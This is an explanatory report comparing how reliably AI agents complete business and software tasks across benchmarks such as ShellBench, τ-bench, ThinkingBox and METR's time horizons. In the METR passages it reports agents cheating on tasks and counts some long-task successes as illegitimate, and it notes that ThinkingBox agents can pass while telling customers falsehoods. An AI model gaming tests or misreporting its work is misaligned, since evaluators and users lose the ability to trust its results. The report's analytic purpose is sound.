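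| Model | pass@1 | pass^3 | pass@1 with fewer criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 74.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 72.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 67.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 64.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 19.4% | 58.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 38.4% |

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of harness. Across the 11 models that ran in every harness, the harnesses' average scores ranged from 42.9% to 45.2%. The harness can still make a difference for a particular model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, passed 65.3% of its runs in Pi and 55.4% in Claude Code. OpenClaw, which belongs to the foundation that led the study, came first by a hundredth of a point but dropped to fourth with fewer criteria, so its lead has no practical meaning.

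Koc and colleagues grouped GPT-6 Astra's three attempts at each ShellBench task in the same harness and at the same effort level. All three attempts passed in 48.8% of these groups (pass^3), one or two passed in 26.3%, and none passed in 24.9%. At least one attempt therefore passed in 75.1% (pass@3). Accuracy was 62.5% throughout. Press coverage has also misreported these results. Rubio-Licht writes that accuracy was 75% and dropped to 49% when the model repeated the tasks two more times, but both numbers describe the same runs.

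Some of the mixed results may come from inconsistent grading, because the judge graded each run only once. In a separate check, it graded 40 pieces of work repeatedly and gave six of them both a pass and a fail. People also graded a sample of individual criteria. The judge matched the human verdict on 89.9% of them, but people confirmed only 64 of its 80 fails, compared with 186 of its 198 passes. These errors could make the scores for whole tasks either too low or too high. The judge's fails were less reliable than its passes, but it passes criteria much more often than it fails them, so even a small share of wrong passes could outnumber the wrong fails.

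### How much is due to clutter and strict grading?

Valid calls stop predicting success when the agent has to find the argument values itself. A single-turn test supplies these values in the request, but in the homework task the agent has to work out which of several submissions is the latest, and on a live website it has to copy the right address from a user's document into a form. A checker for individual calls won't catch a mistake in either case as long as the value has the right type.

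An agent's measured failure rate also depends partly on the grading. One ShellBench task asks for a restaurant where four friends can have dinner after work. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but according to an email it has a private event that evening. Another has a table reserved, but at a branch that is too far away. Allergies, travel times and the usual budget rule out others. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs, but only 152 runs passed, and 331 failed only because the agent didn't name the files behind the decision on budget and timing.

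The friends could have had dinner at the agent's choice in all 331 cases. But the user had asked for those files, and without them would have to search through 180 files to check the choice. Whether the task failed depends on what the user needed the answer for, but ShellBench scores these cases the same as recommending a closed restaurant.

Across all 100 tasks, dropping the two kinds of criteria raises GPT-6 Astra's pass rate by 12.2 points, removing about a third of its failures, and doubles GPT-6 Luna's pass rate. Strict grading therefore accounts for a good part of the low scores, but the best agent still fails one run in four without those criteria.

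The effect of the messy files is harder to estimate. Dropping only the criteria about outdated information raises GPT-6 Astra's score to 70.8%, and dropping only those about sources raises it to 70.5%. The two gains add up to more than 12.2 points, so some criteria must belong to both kinds, such as those about which file settles a conflict. Koc and colleagues did not run the same tasks in tidy workspaces, which would have measured the effect of clutter directly.

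Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of professional work, shows a similar gap between partial and complete success. On its 122 public tasks, the leading agent, built on Gemini 4 Carbon, has a pass rate of 45.9% but a score of 77.4%, presumably because the score gives credit for unfinished work. The score matters only if a person will check the result and fix what is missing.

Even scores on whole tasks don't carry over well from one benchmark to another. On Agents' Last Exam, Kimi 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra are nearly tied, passing 43.4% and 42.6% of the tasks. On ShellBench, with both models at their highest effort level, Kimi passed 43.1% and GPT-6 Astra 64.3%. The benchmarks use different harnesses as well as different tasks, so the change in ranking isn't due to the tasks alone. But a company that chose its agent from either ranking would be relying on an untested assumption that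 the benchmark resembles its own work.

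## How often do agents complete the same business task every time?

Agents with almost the same average score can differ widely in how many tasks they solve every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 48% of 507 business tasks in all 20 of its runs. GPT-5.4 had nearly the same accuracy but solved only 25% of the tasks every time. Tests of this kind began with τ-bench, and researchers have made the tasks harder as agents have improved.

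### τ-bench and τ²-bench

In τ-bench, an agent serves the customers of an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that describe who the customer is, what they want and what they would settle for. The agent sees only the domain policy and its tools, so it has to ask the customer for the rest.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. If she can't do both, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes only if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else in the database, and mentions both $54.04 and $41.64 in its messages.

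Yao and colleagues wrote each task's instructions so that the policy would allow only one correct outcome. To find ambiguous instructions, they ran every shop task at least 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the tasks it rarely or never solved. Some faulty tasks remained, and Sierra's announcement of τ³-bench, the latest version, describes a broad set of corrections.

The simulated customer words things differently in each run, so pass^k on τ-bench depends on both the agent's own randomness and how well it handles changes in the conversation. In 2024, the best model, GPT-4o, succeeded in 61.2% of its runs on retail tasks and 35.2% on airline tasks. Its pass^8 on retail tasks was just under 25%, which is too low for a business to rely on. If GPT-4o had the same 61.2% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, but it solved some tasks nearly every time.

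The customers in τ-bench can only talk to the agent. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds 114 telecom tasks in which customers also have tools. For example, a customer whose mobile data has stopped working has a simulated phone, and the agent must get the customer to check the status bar or turn off airplane mode. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 74% of its runs on retail tasks and 56% on airline tasks, but only 34% on telecom tasks.

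The researchers then removed the customer and let the agent operate the phone itself. Success rates rose by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and by 25 points for o4-mini, another OpenAI model. Much of the difficulty therefore came from guiding someone else through the repair. Agents were also less consistent on the telecom tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about the same pass@1 on the telecom and airline tasks, roughly 49%, but its pass^k fell faster in telecom as k increased.

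All these models are now long outdated. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, reports in its blog post *τ-knowledge* that frontier models routinely exceed 80% pass@1 on the shop, airline and telecom tasks. An average pass@1 of 80% could mean a pass^8 anywhere from 17% to 80%, depending on how the failures are spread across the tasks.

### Banking rules in 698 documents

In the older domains, the agent receives the whole policy and a full list of tools at the start, but in the banking tasks that Sierra added in March 2026, it has to search for both. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes 97 of these tasks and 698 documents about a fictional bank's products, procedures and tools. On average, a task requires information from 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls. Fifty-one of the tools appear only in the documents, and the agent has to find a tool's name there and unlock it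 before using it.

Rules from different documents can also affect each other. For example, one customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending, so an agent that handles the requests in the order they arrive will fail.

| Test | Best model | pass@1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent searches for documents, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
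| Agent receives the right documents, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.7% | 26.8% |
| Agent searches for documents, later update | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |

GPT-5.2's pass^4 of 9.3% means that it solved nine of the 97 tasks in all four runs. The highest pass^4 that Shi and colleagues report at launch is 13.4%, or 13 tasks, from the same model with a different search method, which had a slightly lower pass@1 of 24.7%. Four tasks out of 97 is too small a difference to show that one search method is more dependable.

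The best agent failed in most of its runs even when it was given the right documents and didn't have to search for them. It still had to work out which rules applied and carry out the right steps. Searching may also make agents less consistent. Claude Opus 4.5, with the documents supplied, had a pass^4 about two thirds of its pass@1, while GPT-5.2, which had to search, had a pass^4 little more than a third of its pass@1. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

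Even with all 698 documents in the prompt, the best models succeeded in only about 12% of their runs. Without any documents, agents succeeded in about 2% of runs on average.

For its later update, Sierra tested 11 model variants at their highest reasoning effort and let each one combine keyword search, search by meaning and shell commands. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 20 tasks in all four runs. It made 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2, so it improved by searching more precisely. The search tools also changed, so the gain since March isn't due to the models alone. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.5, so today's best score is probably higher.

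τ³-bench also includes phone calls, in which the simulated customer has an accent, interrupts, and speaks over a poor line from a noisy place. Sierra reports that voice agents completed 26–38% of tasks under these conditions and 31–51% with clean audio. Text agents that reason before answering reached about 85%. Identifying the caller was the main obstacle, because one misheard letter in a name or email address can block everything that follows.

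### ThinkingBox

ThinkingBox, the benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, covers more kinds of business and repeats each task more times. A team at Microsoft built its 507 tasks around five fictional companies: an online shop, a hotel-booking service, a car insurer, a bank and a consulting firm. At the bank and the consulting firm, the agent helps employees with IT and personnel requests. The tasks follow patterns from confidential support cases, but the names and records are invented. The team doesn't claim the tasks are a representative sample of office work.

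The agent works through MCP tools and must follow a policy of 945 to 3,684 words, depending on the company. GPT-5.4 mini plays the customer or employee. It reveals further details only when the agent asks for them, and it can reply at most ten times after the opening request.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. At the start, the booking lists no special requests and a support ticket is open. The agent must add the guest's request to the booking and mark the ticket as solved with the correct resolution. A program then compares the final database with the expected one. The agent can take its steps in any order, but one wrong value, missing change or extra change anywhere in the database fails the run. In this task, a language model also checks whether the agent told the guest that the room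 is subject to availability.

Only 30 of the tasks include a check of the agent's reply. In the other 477, an agent can make the right changes, tell the customer something false, and still pass. An agent can also fail even when the customer is satisfied. In one run, a customer asked about a missing parcel. The agent found the support ticket and explained its status correctly, and the customer said that this solved the problem. The run failed because the agent didn't put the ticket on hold while the carrier investigated, as the policy required.

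Checking the records catches many failures that someone reading the conversation could easily miss. The team reviewed almost 80,000 failed runs by 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent had called a tool that changes records, ended the conversation normally, and received no error message from its last tool call.

### Equal averages, unequal reliability

The team ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task. The table shows seven of these models. Its last three columns divide the 507 tasks into those the agent solved in all 20 runs, in only some, and in none.

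| Model | pass@1 | Published pass^20 | Solved in all 20 runs | Solved in some runs | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 25.4% | 102 | 347 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
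| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

The counts are a better guide than the published pass^20 scores because the paper uses the simpler formula, which tends to overestimate pass^k. With exactly 20 runs, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks that the agent solved every time. For GPT-5.4, that share is 25.2%, the value Microsoft published, not 30.6%. It is 13.4% for Kimi K3 and 7.5% for Qwen3.8-27B.

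Claude Opus 5 seems to be an exception. Its published score of 47.5% is exactly 241 out of 507, but the paper's formula would give a higher score if the model had solved even one other task in 19 of its 20 runs. The paper therefore appears to use the strict count for this model and the more generous formula for others, which exaggerates its lead.

The lead is large even with the strict count. If Claude Opus 5 had an independent 66.5% chance of success in every run of every task, its pass^20 would be 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03%, and it would be unlikely to solve even one of the 507 tasks every time. It solved 241 of them every time, and these tasks account for 71% of its successful runs. The share is 39% for GPT-5.4 and 23% for Kimi K3.

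Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 clearly differ in reliability, although the 1.1-point gap in their accuracy is well within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 solved 462 tasks at least once, compared with 401 for Claude Opus 5, but it was inconsistent on 334 tasks, twice as many as Claude Opus 5. With Claude Opus 5, it would therefore be much easier to decide which tasks to leave to staff.

Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, is even less consistent. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once (pass@20) but only 38 tasks every time.

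GPT-6 Astra is newer than GPT-5.4 and much more consistent, but its accuracy is seven points lower. It solved almost as many tasks every time as Claude Opus 5. Its average is lower because it failed 147 tasks in all 20 runs. Most of those tasks are possible, since there were only 31 tasks that Kimi K3 never solved, so it must have solved at least 116 of the 147. GPT-6 Astra may keep reading certain rules differently from the people who wrote the tests, but we can't tell from the scores whether that is the cause. The team ran models at medium reasoning effort where that setting was available, and the ranking might change at a higher one.

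An agent that completes a task 20 times in a row may still fail on later runs. If its true success rate were 86%, it would have about a 5% chance of passing all 20. Even a failure rate of a few percent would matter to a company that handles thousands of similar requests.

A rare fault in the test can also have a large effect on pass^20. Two language models checked the simulated user's replies for unsupported or contradictory claims. They flagged 10.4% of replies in a sample of GPT-5.4's conversations, compared with 1.7% in Claude Opus 5's. People reviewed some of the flagged replies from conversations with all the tested agents and confirmed only about half.

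Many conversations had no follow-up replies, so this suggests that a few percent of GPT-5.4's runs contained a real error by the simulated user. If such errors made 2.5% of runs fail at random, about 40% of otherwise perfect series of 20 would include at least one failure. The simulated user could therefore account for part of GPT-5.4's inconsistency. The actual effect is probably smaller, because a made-up detail doesn't always make a run fail and the errors may cluster in certain tasks.

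The software that runs the tests is a less likely cause. The team also used it to give the same models 164 short programming problems, five times each. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 93.9% of these runs and solved 88.4% of the problems every time. Five successes are easier than 20, so these results can't be compared directly with those for the business tasks. But they show that GPT-5.4 can be fairly consistent in the same software when it doesn't have to question a user, follow a company's policy and update its records.

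### Differences between businesses

An overall score can be a poor guide to how an agent will do in a particular business. The table shows pass@1 for five of the models at each of the five companies.

| Model | Shop | Car insurer | Hotel booking | Bank | Consulting firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.7% | 65.8% | 50.0% | 70.6% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.3% | 62.7% | 68.1% | 65.3% | 54.6% |
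| GPT-6 Astra | 71.7% | 46.6% | 55.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 82.2% | 50.8% | 61.8% | 41.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.6% | 8.3% | 21.1% | 35.7% | 27.8% |

Each score has a margin of error of roughly 4 to 9 points either way, so small differences mean little. But a hotel company that chose Claude Opus 5 because it leads overall would have picked an agent that scores 18 points below GPT-5.4 on hotel tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 does well on the shop's tasks but almost always fails the insurer's. Its insurance score in Microsoft's first release was somewhat higher, at 14.7%, but still low.

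The 14 models that the team tested without extra training average 58.8% for the shop, 33.2% for the insurer, and between 36% and 40% for the other three companies. The number of steps doesn't explain these differences. Insurance tasks take an average of 4.7 actions, close to the shop's 4.4, while hotel tasks take 8.8 and still have a higher average score than insurance.

The team suggests that models may be more familiar with how online shops work. The shop also has the shortest policy, at 945 words, compared with 2,471 for the insurer. An experiment from the original τ-bench fits both explanations. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its success rate fell by 4.4 percentage points in the shop but by 22.4 at the airline, where rules such as those on baggage were more arbitrary. An agent can apparently handle many returns and exchanges with common sense alone,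 so a high score in retail is weak evidence that an agent will follow a company's less familiar policies.

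## Why do agents fail more as tasks get longer?

When tasks range from a few minutes of human work to many hours, agents fail more often on the longer ones. The simplest explanation is that every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. The number of steps didn't explain why ThinkingBox's insurance tasks were harder for agents than its hotel tasks, but all of those tasks were fairly short.

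### The arithmetic of small errors

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes a task of n steps with probability

success rate = pⁿ

An agent with 99% accuracy per step completes 82% of 20-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. Solving for n gives the longest task that the agent can complete with a chosen success rate s:

n = ln s / ln p

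| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a test of single steps, but it cuts the error rate to a tenth, so the agent can finish tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests of short tasks can therefore make progress seem to slow when it hasn't. To finish a task half the time, a model needs an accuracy per step of 50% if the task has one step, 71% if it has two, 84% if it has four, 92% if it has eight and 96% if it has sixteen, so each doubling in length takes a smaller gain in accuracy than the one before.

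The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that errors are independent, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. None of this is quite true of real tasks. In the refund example, looking up an order is much easier than deciding whether the policy covers the damage, so a few more lookups would make the task longer without making it much harder.

Agents complete more tasks when they recover from mistakes. If an agent repairs half of its mistakes before they do harm, its effective accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5% per step, and it completes 61% of 100-step tasks.

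The success rate also rises if mistakes cluster in certain runs. Suppose half of an agent's runs never go wrong, and the other half go wrong at 2% of steps. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but the agent completes 57% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%, because its mistakes occur in fewer runs.

### A hundred turns of addition

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They wanted to measure execution alone, meaning how well a model carries out a plan it already has. Their prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model didn't need to plan or recall facts from its training.

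The researchers used open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Even the best one, Qwen3-32B, got fewer than half of its sequences entirely right by turn 15. If the error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per step to produce that result, which doesn't fit with near-perfect first steps. When the researchers measured each turn separately, they found that accuracy fell as the sequence went on.

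A longer conversation might be harder for a model to use whatever it contains, or earlier mistakes might lead to more. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length does some harm by itself. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added errors to the history.

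Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because language models learn largely by predicting how a text continues. After a long series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation.

Larger models lost less accuracy as tasks got longer, but they were no better at handling earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct, but their accuracy also fell as the history filled with mistakes.

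Reasoning before each answer removed the effect of earlier mistakes. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 no matter how many of their earlier answers were wrong, even if all of them were. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to those answers. They also suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may weaken its tendency to continue a pattern.

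Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. The researchers looked for the longest list of numbers that each model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get beyond six numbers. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. By the formula above, GPT-5 would make one error in about 9,800 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 one in about 1,900. Their accuracy per step would be 99.99% and 99.95%, a small difference that lets GPT-5 handle a list five times as long.

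Most of today's strongest agents reason before they act, so self-conditioning may affect them less. But the experiment that supports this tested Qwen3 models from 2025 on simple addition. An agent that refunds the wrong amount will also find its mistake in the shop's records, where it is harder to ignore than an old answer in a conversation.

Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in failed runs from more realistic tests, using other researchers' notes on those runs. They looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, and estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on the simulated shopping site WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a text-based test of household tasks. These estimates are weaker evidence than the experiment, because an agent might also repeat mistakes when the task is too hard for it.

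### Measuring length in human time

Steps are easy to count in a series of sums, but two agents may take very different numbers of steps to complete the same real task. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR paid professionals to attempt the task and averaged the times of those who succeeded.

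In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs an agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%. These lengths are in human time, and agents usually finish several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

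The table gives METR's estimates for seven models. The estimates for the six newest models come from *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page by Metavert, which copied them from METR's data file in October 2026. The file's last logged update was in May. The GPT-5 estimates come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that relays METR's original report on an earlier set of tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon |
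|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 |

Horizons have doubled about every four months since 2023, but the individual estimates are rough. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5 to 61 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test has few very long tasks, and that the human completion times for these are more often guesses than for shorter tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

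The human times add further uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that if these times were systematically off by as much as two people's times typically differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis.

Cheating has also made horizons harder to measure. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it got a 50% horizon of about 11 hours if it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these estimates robust.

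METR published a larger update in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes new tasks that are much longer or more open-ended than the old ones. Models continued to improve quickly on work that a program can check, but did less well where success depends on judgment. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff found useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in the title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

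### Do agents have a half-life?

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to read METR's results. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. An agent with a half-life of two hours would complete half of all two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks. This is the pⁿ model with minutes in place of steps, and it predicts that

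80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

for every agent, however good it is.

All seven ratios in the table are between 0.10 and 0.23, below the 0.32 expected from a constant failure rate. At a constant failure rate, Claude Opus 4.6 would have an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, but METR's estimate is 70 minutes. Uncertainty about its 50% horizon could explain this one case. Such uncertainty is less likely to explain all seven, although the models attempted many of the same tasks, so their results aren't independent. METR's type of curve can produce a ratio of 0.32, so it didn't force the ratios to be lower. Overestimating all the human times by the same factor wouldn't change the ratios either.

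Agents fail more often on short tasks than their half-life would suggest, most likely because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had the same half-life on all of these tasks, six runs would all end the same way on only 3% to 7% of them, not on two thirds.

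A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a low ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon, even if the failure rate within each task is constant. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon is 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. METR's data therefore rule out a single failure rate for all tasks, but Ord's idea could still hold within each task.

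An extra minute of human time doesn't always make a task harder for an agent by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls within this 2-to-30-minute range, so a small change in ability can move it a long way.

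The shape of the curve matters most to a business that needs very high reliability. If Claude Opus 4.6 had a constant failure rate, it would succeed 99% of the time on tasks that take a person about 10 minutes. Extending METR's fitted curve gives about 20 seconds instead. Neither estimate is reliable, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

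Agents' success rates inside AI companies also vary widely between tasks of similar length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

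*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such data with projections from METR's trend. The comparison implies an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the projection for September 2026 was 26.7 hours. That projection came from general ability scores, not from a METR test, so the gap doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. But the gap is a good reason not to assume that a horizon measured on tidy, self-contained tasks applies to everyday work. METR also warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work.

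### Four lengths, three kinds of work

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) compared tasks of different lengths within software engineering, web research and document processing. They wrote 396 tasks and sorted them into four bands by estimated human time, with 33 tasks from each field in each band. A short software task might be fixing one function, and a very long one might be converting a program from Python 2 to Python 3. The document tasks range from changing the format of a single table to merging five linked technical specifications into one document without contradictions.

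Ten open models attempted every task three times in each of two harnesses, for 23,392 completed runs. One harness used the basic ReAct loop, and the other also let the agent keep notes. Keeping notes didn't help on long tasks. The researchers divided each task into three to six weighted parts and gave partial credit for each part the agent completed. The table shows the average partial-credit score in the basic harness, on a scale from 0 to 1.

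| Kind of work | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Software scores fell by half, while document scores barely changed. This is partly because the time a task takes a person poorly predicts how many steps an agent needs. The researchers estimate that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need 4 to 8 tool calls, because an agent can read and rewrite a whole file at once. A software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. At 97% accuracy per call, an agent would complete 83% of tasks with 6 calls but 54% of tasks with 20.

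When only fully completed tasks were counted, average pass@1 fell from 76.3% in the shortest band to 52.1% in the longest. The three strongest models, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, dropped only from about 94% to about 81%. Scores on short tasks were a poor guide to the rest of the ranking. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest score on short tasks, 94.9%, but fell to 66.7% on the longest, behind all three.

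The test's limits may have caused some of the failures on long tasks. The harness stopped a run after a fixed number of steps, which the paper gives as 50 in one place and 70 in another, or after 120,000 tokens of input. The researchers estimated that the longest tasks could take 60 steps, so even the higher limit would leave an agent only 10 to spare.

### Do failures speed up?

Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than a constant error rate per step would predict. They assume that tasks in the 30–120 minute band have four times as many steps as the shortest ones. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of the shortest tasks, so at a constant error rate it would have passed 0.758⁴, or 33%, of those in the longer band. It passed only 22.2%.

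The same calculation for all ten models doesn't support this conclusion. Eight did better than predicted, including DeepSeek V3, which passed 84.8% when the formula gives 74.5%. In the 5–30 minute band, where the researchers assume twice as many steps, six models did worse than predicted and four did better. The predictions are also probably too low, because the short tasks vary in difficulty, which raises the average of p⁴ just as it raises pass^k. The researchers didn't measure how much longer the tasks were for an agent, so these results can't show whether failures speed up.

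The researchers also cite as evidence the runs that ended before the agent completed the first part of the task. These rose from 1% of GLM-4.5 Air's runs on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. The researchers see this as a sign that one error leads to another. But an agent that fails so early has had less time to accumulate mistakes, and long tasks may also have harder first parts.

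Results also varied more on long tasks than on short ones for the best four models, and less for the weakest. This mostly follows from the average success rates, though Khanal and colleagues call it a sign of capability. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it rises as p drops from 94% to 80% and falls as p drops from 18% to 5%.

### Detecting disorganised tool use

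Khanal and colleagues also tried to detect the moment when an agent loses its way, which they call a meltdown. Their program looks at the agent's last five tool calls and computes their entropy, a measure of how varied they are:

H = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

where qᵢ is the share of the five calls that went to tool i. H is 0 if all five calls used the same tool and 2.32 if they used five different ones. The program reports a meltdown when H is above 1.711 and higher than it was five calls earlier.

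With five calls, H can exceed 1.711 only if the agent used at least four different tools. A healthy run can easily do this, for example by listing a folder, reading two files, rewriting one of them and running the tests. An agent that keeps calling the same tool has an entropy of 0 and never triggers the alarm, even though the researchers name such loops as a typical sign of meltdown. Five calls are also too few to reveal a gradual drift in tool choice.

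These weaknesses may explain a result that the researchers call a paradox. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 had the best partial-credit scores on the longest tasks but also the most meltdowns, which occurred in 19% and 13% of their runs. No other model had more than 4%. The researchers suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes become unmanageable. But strong models may also use a wider range of tools. Llama 3.3 70B never triggered the alarm, although it failed 45% of the longest tasks.

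### Constant errors, spreading errors and recovery

If an agent's failure rate rose during a task, its 80% horizon would be more than 0.32 of its 50% horizon, because most failures would come late. If the rate fell, for example because the agent got better at catching its mistakes, the ratio would be lower. METR's ratios are all below 0.32, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks also lowers the ratio, and undetected cheating could too. METR reviewed apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. Counting such runs as successes lengthens the 50% horizon more than the 80% horizon.

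Sinha and colleagues have the best evidence for self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, because they changed the history and kept everything else the same. But self-conditioning can't explain why their models completed so few sequences without a mistake. A sequence counts as a failure from the first wrong total, so later mistakes don't change the result. Until then, success depends on how well the model handles a long but correct history.

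At a fixed average error rate, correlation concentrates errors in fewer runs, so more runs have none. For example, if all of an agent's errors fall in half of its runs, the other half are error-free. Khanal and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that correlated errors make long tasks fail far more often.

When a mistake causes further errors, an agent can fail a task it could otherwise have saved. A coding agent that breaks a test can usually fix it, unless the mistake leads it to misread the error message and damage other files. These further errors also lower partial-credit scores, because the agent gets less of the remaining work right.

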